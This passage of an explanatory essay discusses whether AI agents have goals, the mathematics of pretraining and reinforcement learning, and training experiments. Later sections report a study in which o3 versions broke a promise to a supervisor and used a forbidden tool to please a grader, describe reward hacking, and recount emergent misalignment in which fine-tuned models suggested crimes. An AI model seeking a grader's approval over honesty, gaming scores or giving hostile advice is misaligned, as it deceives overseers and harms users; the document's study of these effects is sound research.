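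Dennett thought this strategy was more than a convenient shortcut. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes him as saying that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He was willing to count even a thermostat as a minimal case of a believer.

Philosophers now call this general approach interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's (2025) definition, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. This does not require consciousness or any particular internal mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example that beliefs and desires help to explain what people do but not what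 an apple does. People still meet the condition even though physics could in principle explain their behaviour too.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman spell out "sufficiently well" by looking for sets of beliefs and desires that are coherent and fairly simple, and that give accurate, powerful and manageable predictions. The script fails this test because "it clicks the top row" predicts everything it does, including its failure when the fare sells out. The booking agent does better because "it wants the cheapest ticket" predicts its move to a second site, which no rule about rows would have predicted.

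A single purchase is weak evidence, however, because beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. The agent may have bought the £34 ticket because it wanted the cheapest fare and believed this was it, or because it wanted the fastest train and was wrong about the timetable. An observer can separate these explanations by changing the situation. If the agent wants the cheapest fare, it should switch when a £29 ticket appears, ignore a faster train at £40, and make the same choices if the user asks for "the lowest price" instead of "the cheapest train". Smolin and Wilder used this kind of prediction to test whether one inferred degree of belief can predict a model's answers to many different prompts.

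### Which goal, and how stable?

Even a long series of purchases may not reveal an agent's exact goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates the problem with the example of a mouse running through a maze towards some cheese. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. Similarly, the goal of an agent that buys tickets might be the cheapest ticket, the cheapest ticket that arrives before midnight, or a satisfied customer. All three goals predict the same purchase when the cheapest ticket arrives before midnight and satisfies the customer.

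In their example of a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering at random. Similarly, if York had only one train with one fare that Friday, an observer could not tell from the purchase whether the agent cared about price. Having a goal is also different from being able to reach it. An agent whose card the bank declines may have the same goal as one that gets the ticket.

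Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples show that some questions about goals have no precise answer. But "the system wants the cheapest ticket" and "the system wants the fastest train" predict different purchases whenever the fastest train costs more. Observers can therefore rule out many goals without finding a single correct description of the one that remains.

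Instability is a more serious problem for language models. Murray Shanahan and others note that a small change in a prompt can greatly alter a model's behaviour. If the agent buys the £34 ticket when the user writes "cheapest train" but the £62 one when the user writes "cheapest train please", no simple desire explains both choices. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that each session creates a new agent with its own goals. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the seemingly inconsistent behaviour.

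Goldstein and Levinstein find that agents which carry out long tasks, such as writing and debugging software, behave much more like things with beliefs and desires than chatbots do. But they see reasons for caution and leave open whether these agents actually have beliefs and desires. An agent gets its goal from the user's prompt and may start the next session with no memory of it. Its tendencies also come from several sources, including pretraining, later training and the prompt, with no clear order of priority among them.

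The point about prompts seems the weakest of these, since a human assistant whose employer asks for the cheapest train also gets the goal from someone else.

 Nobody concludes from this that the assistant has no goal.

### Internal states that represent the fares

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. No real computer could hold such a table. If one did, it would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* similarly objects that interpretationism credits artificial systems with too many mental states.

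Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, avoid this result by requiring the right kind of internal state. To believe that £34 is the lowest fare, the agent must have a state that represents this fact and plays a belief's part in producing its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions on representation from the philosophical literature. Applied to the booking, they are roughly these:

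- Some pattern in the agent's activations carries information about which fare is lowest.
- The pattern affects what the agent does, so changing it would change the purchase.
- The agent reasons with it in familiar ways, for example by combining "this fare has sold out" with "the user wants the cheapest" to conclude that it should look elsewhere.
- Relations between the patterns mirror relations between the things they represent, so that the pattern for £34 lies between those for £31 and £48.
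- A process of selection, such as training, produced the pattern because it carried this information.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions. They don't think this is enough for beliefs and desires, because beliefs must also work together with desires to guide action, and do so reliably when the prompt changes. On this account, the £34 purchase alone can't show whether the agent had a goal, because an agent without that goal might buy the same ticket in the same way.

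The relevant state can also be stored in text outside the network. *AI Wellbeing* discusses simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 from a language model and a written record of memories. One character started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the characters consulted their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. The booking agent might keep a note reading "find the lowest fare" and read it before each step. One could then test whether the note guides the agent simply by deleting it.

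A representational account also gives a stricter sense of "decide". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could watch what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. The booking agent may likewise have compared the fares and expected £34 to be the lowest, or it may have learned to click whatever a site labels "best price". Putting that label on a £50 ticket would help show which.

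Representationalists therefore predict that researchers could find the state that stands for the lowest fare and change the purchase by altering it. Goldstein and Levinstein expect progress to be easier on this account than on interpretationism, because researchers can inspect every number in a language model.

### The case for full attribution

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that both approaches start in the wrong place. They begin with ordinary observations instead of a theory of mind or a study of the network. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. From observations like this, they argue step by step to a full set of mental states. For the booking agent, the argument would go as follows:

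1. The agent reliably gives correct answers to questions about fares, so it knows things about fares.
2. Anything that knows something also believes it.
3. Answering a question is an action, and so is buying a ticket.
4. Anything that acts has intentions, which set the goals of its actions.

Cappelen and Dever argue through a chain of inferences that ChatGPT has beliefs and goals. They claim that each step is reasonable unless strong evidence counts against it, but not that it holds by necessity. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, which they call the "Whole Hog Thesis". They deliberately leave consciousness aside.

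A sceptic might accept that goals require a capacity for pleasure, but argue that the agent has no such capacity and so has no goals. Cappelen and Dever answer that the conclusion should depend on which claim is better supported, that the agent has goals or that it lacks a capacity for pleasure. They compare this to a murder that only a gun owner could have committed. If the suspect has signed a confession, the police should conclude that he owned a gun. If they have only a motive, and a careful search turns up no gun, they should consider that he may be innocent.

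The conclusion then depends on how well supported the first observation is. Cappelen and Dever point out that people recognise one another's beliefs without examining brains. But language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people answer questions, so they would produce text that looks like an answer whether or not they understood the question. Conversation is therefore weaker evidence about language models than about people. The purchase is better evidence because it requires the agent to deal with a sold-out fare and a working payment system, neither of which is affected by how convincing its sentences sound.

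Cappelen and Dever also explain where a model's aims could come from. Evolution gave the heart its function of pumping blood, and designers gave the juicer its function. They propose that training can give a model functions in a similar way, since it keeps and strengthens weights that score well. This might explain a lasting aim, such as telling the truth, but it explains the York booking less well, because that goal came from a prompt after training had ended.

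They hold that poor performance does not show the absence of a mind, so a few mistaken bookings would not trouble them. But their argument predicts that the abilities will occur together. An agent that says £34 is the lowest fare should also act on that claim, plan around it and revise it when a user corrects it. If agents regularly had some of these abilities without the others, the steps from answering to believing and from acting to intending would lose their support.

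### Projection, choice and judgement

Many sceptics think the first observation is a mistake, because people see minds behind any fluent text. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed this in the 1960s with ELIZA, his program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after exchanging a few messages with it, she asked him to leave the room. A 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that two thirds of the American adults surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, according to *The Language Trap*. *Stochastic Parrots*, as quoted in ACM Queue, warns that people's tendency to "impute meaning where there is none" can mislead researchers as well as the public.

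Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. On such a view, "the agent wanted the cheapest ticket" is true in the way "Hamlet wanted revenge" is true. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues more radically that words have meaning only if their producer has the right kind of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. The paper still allows that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs, so the user could learn from the agent's message when the train leaves, although nobody meant anything by it.

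Projection explains why people would believe an AI system has a mind even if it had none. It doesn't show that the system has none, since people also infer that their friends have minds from what they say, and are right. But if projection fully explains this belief, the goals users infer from a model's conversation should poorly predict what it does elsewhere. For example, an agent might write at length about saving the user money and then buy the first ticket on the page regardless of price. Observers can check for this by looking only at the agent's purchases.

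Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) makes a different objection. It distinguishes deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement and draws on things no calculation includes, such as emotion and the experience of living a human life. By this standard, the agent decided on the £34 ticket by comparing prices. If that train arrived at two in the morning and the passenger were a frail man of 85, someone would have to weigh saving £14 against a night on a station bench, and Weizenbaum would call that a choice.

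His objection was partly moral. He accepted that computers might reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but held that people should not give them such tasks, because the decisions would have a basis that no human being should accept. Good performance by a machine doesn't answer this moral objection, though it would be relevant to the narrower claim that machines can't take the passenger's circumstances into account.

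In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a related distinction between "reckoning" and "judgement". He used "reckoning" for calculation, however sophisticated, which computers do well. He used "judgement" for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Someone who judges knows the difference between the world and a representation of it, and cares whether the representation is right. Smith did not rule out machines that judge, but he saw no sign that current methods were leading to them.

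Suppose the second site lists a ticket at £3.40 because of an obvious decimal-point error, or still sells seats on a train that a strike has cancelled. An agent that only reckons with the displayed prices would buy, while one with judgement would suspect that the display was wrong, because what matters is getting a passenger to London. On Smith's account, current systems should therefore fail when their data do not match the world. Experiments can test for such failures, but an agent that avoided them might still not care about the passenger, and it is unclear what behaviour would show that it did.

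### Who would hold the goal?

If there was a goal in the York booking, something must have had it, and "the AI" could mean several things. Chalmers discusses them in the most detail in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has what he calls "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not these are real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach concentrates on the mechanics and avoids the more interesting issue of experience. The mechanics are still a reasonable place to start if a goal means what behaviour steers towards.

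According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers looks for a single system that actually processes the user's words and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, and has coherent quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires that match the ones it appears to have. He considers four main candidates:

- **The model**, meaning the network's design and weights. Chalmers rejects it because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. While one copy looks for a cheap ticket from York, another may be buying someone a first-class seat.
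- **The hardware.** A data centre in New York may process one step of the booking and one in Texas the next, and a single chip can serve many users at once.
- **The virtual instance**, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. This fits the York booking well, unless the company switches the conversation to another model halfway through.
- **The thread**, meaning a series of such instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. Chalmers prefers this candidate, because the same thread looks for the £31 ticket and buys the £34 one even if the model changes in between.

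Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who studies animal and artificial minds, argues that none of the four is a lasting subject. Successive steps of processing share only the transcript and similar weights, he says, which is too little to connect them psychologically. If he is right, the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, and nothing in the York booking held a goal from the first site through to the second.

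Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes from step to step. For each token, a model stores numbers that its attention steps can use later. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's leading ones, the step that follows 100 earlier tokens can use 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links, from 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, and each link carries 128 numbers. They therefore favour the virtual instance over the thread. Birch could answer that the same model can recompute all these numbers from the transcript, so they may add less to the connection than their quantity suggests.

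Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the goal belongs to a persona, a character that the model simulates, either as it appears in one conversation or wherever the model produces it. Suppose that halfway through the booking the user tells the agent to play an extravagant travel agent, and it buys the £62 ticket. If the goal belongs to the conversation, one agent has changed its mind, but if it belongs to the character, another agent has taken over. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda add that a model that seems to deceive while playing a part may be following an instruction, with no intention of its own to deceive.

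These candidates lead to different predictions. If the model has goals, some preferences should persist across unrelated conversations and characters. If the conversation has them, they should appear with the prompt and disappear when the session ends. If a persona has them, traits and aims should change together when the character changes, and return when the same character appears in another conversation. The persona selection model, a theory that post-training mainly selects and refines one such character, makes a similar prediction about the effects of training a model on a narrow task.

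## What training optimises: copying human text and earning reward

The tendencies behind the goal in the York booking came from training, whether the goal belonged to a model, a conversation or a persona. The pretraining objective measures how well the model predicts text, and the reinforcement learning objective measures how well the model's own output scores. The formulas for these objectives show in what sense, and to what extent, a model imitates people.

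### The prediction loss

In pretraining, the software checks the model's probabilities against the token that did come next and computes

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. If it gave it only 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and certainty would have cost nothing. The loss for a whole passage is the sum over its tokens. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on training software, gives the same sum for a later stage, in which a model learns from example answers to instructions.

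In the earlier tea sentence, the model gave "cup", "mug" and "bowl" probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. If the author wrote "mug", the loss is 1.35. By calculus, the loss falls fastest if the score of "mug" is raised in proportion to 1 − 0.260 = 0.740, and the scores of "cup" and "bowl" are lowered in proportion to 0.705 and 0.035. The software finds the weights that produced those scores and changes each of them slightly.

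Over many texts, the model gets the lowest average loss by matching how often people write each word. If people write "cup" 70% of the time and "mug" 30%, a model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A more confident model, with 0.9 and 0.1, averages 0.76, and one with 0.5 for each word averages 0.69. More generally, standard training minimises the model's divergence from the distribution of its training text (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*).

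Training a model to predict human text is imitation in the strict sense, and it extends to people's mistakes. If a fifth of the sentences naming Australia's capital said it was Sydney, the loss would be lowest for a model that gave Sydney a probability of 0.2, because the loss depends only on what people wrote and not on whether it is true.

### Does predicting text require knowing what it is about?

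A model given the text "The train left York at 10:17 and took 2 hours and 6 minutes, so it reached London at" should predict "12:23". With 1,440 possible departure times and perhaps 300 plausible durations, there are 432,000 combinations, most of which have never appeared in print. A model that can work out the hour but has to guess among 60 possible minutes has a loss of ln 60, or about 4.09, while the loss is almost zero for a model that can add times. Training therefore favours weights that perform the addition, although the objective is still to match what a person wrote.

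Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, disputes that this amounts to knowledge of the world. In a September 2025 interview published as *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that nobody could emulate trillions of tokens of internet text without building a model of the world. Sutton answered that language models mimic people, who have such a model, and that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. A commenter in the forum discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton* sided with Patel, arguing that a system trained only to predict still learns powerful abstractions because it has to compress its data.

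Sutton describes the objective correctly, but the objective doesn't determine which method a network learns. What people write about trains depends partly on trains themselves, so a model of trains may be the most efficient way to predict what they write.

It also doesn't guarantee that a network learns the good method. If nearly every journey in the training text took exactly two hours, a model could do very well by adding two to the hour and copying the minutes. It would then write "12:17" for the York train. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a real case in which a network trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. A network may also never learn some rules about rare subjects, because a rule that matters for one token in a million barely changes the average loss.

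### From human preferences to a score

Post-training often begins with more imitation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to users' requests, and OpenAI trained the model to predict those answers. At this stage the model still copies people, but they are a small, selected group.

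The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. Nine answers give 36 pairs, each with a preferred member. Developers ask for comparisons because, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, this avoids the inconsistencies that arise when people assign the scores themselves. A second network, the reward model, turns the comparisons into a score r for each answer, using the rule

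p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this rule to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the rule gives a 0.73 probability that a contractor will prefer A. The reward model's loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the contractor's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if B.

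The reward model also learns by imitation, but it imitates people's judgments instead of their writing. Only the differences between its scores are meaningful, because adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. The people whose judgments it imitates often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

AI models now do some of the judging. To train the reward model for helpfulness used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

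### Reward and imitation in one formula

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The usual objective is

average reward − β × drift

Drift, which the literature calls Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting version. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the texts the model now writes. An answer whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 contributes ln 3, or about 1.10. The developer chooses β, which sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift.

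Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a pretrained model has three possible answers to a question. It usually gives a vague one, which scores 0. It sometimes gives an adequate one, which scores 1, and very occasionally an excellent one, which scores 2. The formula gives these probabilities:

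| | Vague (0) | Adequate (1) | Excellent (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| β = 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 |

With a large β the model still writes much as its human sources did, while with a small β reward decides almost everything. For any β, the probability of an answer is a product of its probability under the pretrained model and a term that depends on its reward, so it makes little sense to ask whether such a model imitates or optimises. An answer that the pretrained model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

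Without the penalty, the best model would give the excellent answer every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse onto the top-scoring text would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. They add that researchers have seen milder versions of it in translation, summarising and storytelling. They regard the pretrained model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it, and they credit the method's success more to the penalty than to the reward. InstructGPT's objective also had a third term, the log probability of ordinary pretraining text, which OpenAI added because reward training had made the model worse at standard language tests.

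This account fits the chat assistants of 2022 better than later systems trained to solve problems. For its model R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty kept the model close to a recent version of itself and only indirectly to human text. The penalty's effect in chat models is also in doubt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased a model's measured reward for the same amount of drift, but not the true reward that the measurement was meant to estimate.

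### One update, step by step

A developer does not need a reward model if a program can check the answer. DeepSeek's method for such problems starts by sampling several answers to one question from the current model. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes four answers. One computes 340 + 68 and another 240 + 168, and both arrive at 408. The third slips in a carry and gets 398, and the fourth gets 41. The checker gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The software compares each with the group:

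advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update raises the probability of every token in the first two answers and lowers it for every token in the other two. If these were the only four possible answers, each with a probability of 0.25, a small step might add 0.1 to the scores of the correct answers and subtract 0.1 from the scores of the wrong ones. Each correct answer would then have a probability of about 0.275 and each wrong one about 0.225, so the chance of getting 408 would rise from 50% to 55%.

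The reward calculation doesn't use a human-written solution, and the checker tests only the final answer. Reasoning in which two mistakes cancelled out would therefore earn the same reward as correct reasoning, and training would make the model more likely to repeat both mistakes.

A rare success has a larger effect. If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73, against −0.58 for each of the others. If all four had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least sometimes, and when reward training starts, that behaviour depends on what the model learned from human text.

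### From Go to mathematics

DeepMind's programs for the board game Go showed early on how far a system can get with reward and no human examples. AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by strong amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017), and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the imitation and began with only the rules and random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovering much of standard Go strategy and finding new strategies. DeepMind's paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

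DeepMind also trained a comparison network on games by human players. That network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within about a day. The reward had selected for winning, which was by then a different skill from matching human play.

Training a system to predict data teaches it to imitate people only if people produced the data. AlphaGo Zero learned partly by prediction, but its data came from games it played against itself. Its network learned to predict which moves the program's search would choose and who would win each game. The search then used the improved network to find better moves, which became the next targets for prediction.

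Go is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because its rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and only the final result matters. Mathematics has some of the same advantages. DeepSeek built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model without first showing it worked examples. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

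R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, up to thousands of tokens, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Only correct answers were rewarded, not checking itself, so this habit can't have come from copying examples during that stage. But R1-Zero, unlike AlphaGo Zero, started from a model trained on a great deal of human writing, and people write "wait" when they notice a mistake.

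### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

In an influential paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned how much the reward had added. They compared models before and after training on checkable problems, giving each model many attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256.

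The models trained by reward did better with one try at each problem, but the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its reward-trained version did. In another experiment, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that training by reward had taught the models no new solutions, only to find more often the ones they could already reach.

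Lucky guesses don't explain the result. When the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 problems that a pretrained model rarely solved, they found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. A program also can't easily pass a full set of tests by chance. There is less evidence that the old model already contained the new model's solutions. Part of that evidence is a check of how probable the old model was to produce those solutions, but it covered only two competition problems.

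Yue and colleagues also added a penalty for drift, with β at 0.001, but it did not preserve the lost solutions. The model did about as well on a single try as it did without the penalty, but much worse with 128 tries. In contrast, training a small model to copy the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 improved its results at every number of tries. Here imitation expanded a model's abilities and reward did not, which is the reverse of what happened in Go. However, the small model was copying another AI system that had been trained partly with reward.

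*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the conclusion less clear-cut by arguing that more reliable steps can amount to a new ability. If a proof needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes about one attempt in 70,000 and would almost certainly fail even with 256 tries. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, though only the reliability of its existing skills has changed.

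*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a pretrained model had failed in all 256 tries, and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. Part of that gain could be luck, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will usually fail 256 times in a row, and may then succeed in the next 256 tries. A second experiment is harder to explain by luck. When the researchers updated the model only on the hardest group of problems, it solved more problems on difficult tests within 256 tries than the pretrained model had.

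Average results can hide both the problems a model gains and those it loses, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends counting both. It also distinguishes keeping rare solutions, making known ones reliable and discovering new ones. Ordinary reward training mainly makes known solutions reliable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found something similar inside the networks. Training mostly amplified existing features linked to reasoning, but 13 others rose from almost nothing.

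The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might give different results. Some later systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so whatever limit the 2025 experiments showed does not apply to all systems.

### Does either kind of training give a system a goal?

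Sutton holds that predicting text does not give a system a substantive goal. He accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel proposed that language models have the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton replied that this was "not a substantive goal", because predicting tokens does not influence them. Without a goal, he said, no action is better or worse than another, and the model never finds out whether it said the right thing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, expect the next generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience.

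The argument is strong against a model that has only been through pretraining, because its loss is calculated on existing text that the model cannot change. But a model trained to solve mathematics problems produces its own attempts and learns from the results, much as Sutton recommends. When Patel raised this, Sutton conceded that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof. He thought mathematics was a special case, since what follows from an assumption can be computed, while the effects of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. He also objects that language models stop learning once people start using them. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models' share of intelligence at roughly a quarter.

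Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training a system with reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led up to it, which was probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes the rewards, but its training has not strengthened a tendency to seize the button. Turner compared this with evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that care about their genes. A trained system may pursue something that only coincided with reward during training, like the delivery cart that headed for door 4.

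Turner limited the argument to methods that strengthen past behaviour, as the update for 17 × 24 does. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. AlphaGo Zero is a plausible example, since its search looks ahead for moves that lead to a win. Turner later withdrew one of his reasons, which was that a system would learn about reward only after its main goals had formed. Language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a plan to please the grader from the start. He still did not expect ordinary training to produce a system that reliably prefers reward to doing the task.

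Højmark and colleagues, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, a weaker tendency that they call reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could not finish without a certain tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

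The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. A simple urge to finish tasks can't explain the 9% rate, because the copies that kept their promise gave up the task even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted it done. OpenAI has separately reported that, as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their tasks were graded.

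These results show that reward-seeking can develop, which is consistent with Turner's argument that it is not inevitable. They don't show whether the model sought the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, because Højmark and colleagues' measure counts both. The released o3 also went through further training. Still, a tendency to look for the grader and follow its preferences is hard to describe as copying what people wrote.

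### What a score leaves out

The Vatican's phrase "quantitative data" describes reward much better than a line about tea, because people have to turn whatever they want from a system into a single number before training can increase it.

R1-Zero's reward depended only on its final answer and tags, not on readability, and the model mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate. DeepSeek also avoided reward models for reasoning problems, because during long training a language model finds ways to raise a reward model's score without improving its answers. DeepSeek used preferences to train R1 only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

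Training a system to raise an incomplete score can do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score unhackable if raising it never leaves people with less of what they want, and show that scores that leave things out usually fail this test. Suppose a household wants a clean kitchen and a clean hall, but scores its robot only on the kitchen. Cleaning an almost spotless kitchen instead of a filthy hall raises the score, but leaves the house dirtier than if the robot had cleaned the hall.

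Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, raters may prefer answers with references because references usually accompany accurate statements. A model rewarded for references can then learn to supply them whether or not the statements are true. A separate reward for accuracy would help only where someone can check the statements.

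## Training experiments: do models learn outputs or characters?

A model that adds references because raters liked them may have learned only that habit. Or it may have learned to write like someone who wants to seem well informed, and would probably show off in other ways too. Its answers to the training questions look the same either way. Researchers can tell which it learned by changing one narrow part of a model's training and checking what else changes in its behavior. If models learn only outputs, training on computer code should affect their code and little else.

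### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for Python code with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want.

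The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code or, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, on insecure code with an educational purpose. In the educational control, the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. The programs were much the same as in the main experiment, so the code alone can't explain the hostility. The answers differed in what they implied about whoever wrote them.

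Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any field produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

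Even so, most answers from such models are harmless. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 unrelated prompts, eight times each. The model trained on medical examples gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on finance 34.5%, and the one trained on sport 27.3%.

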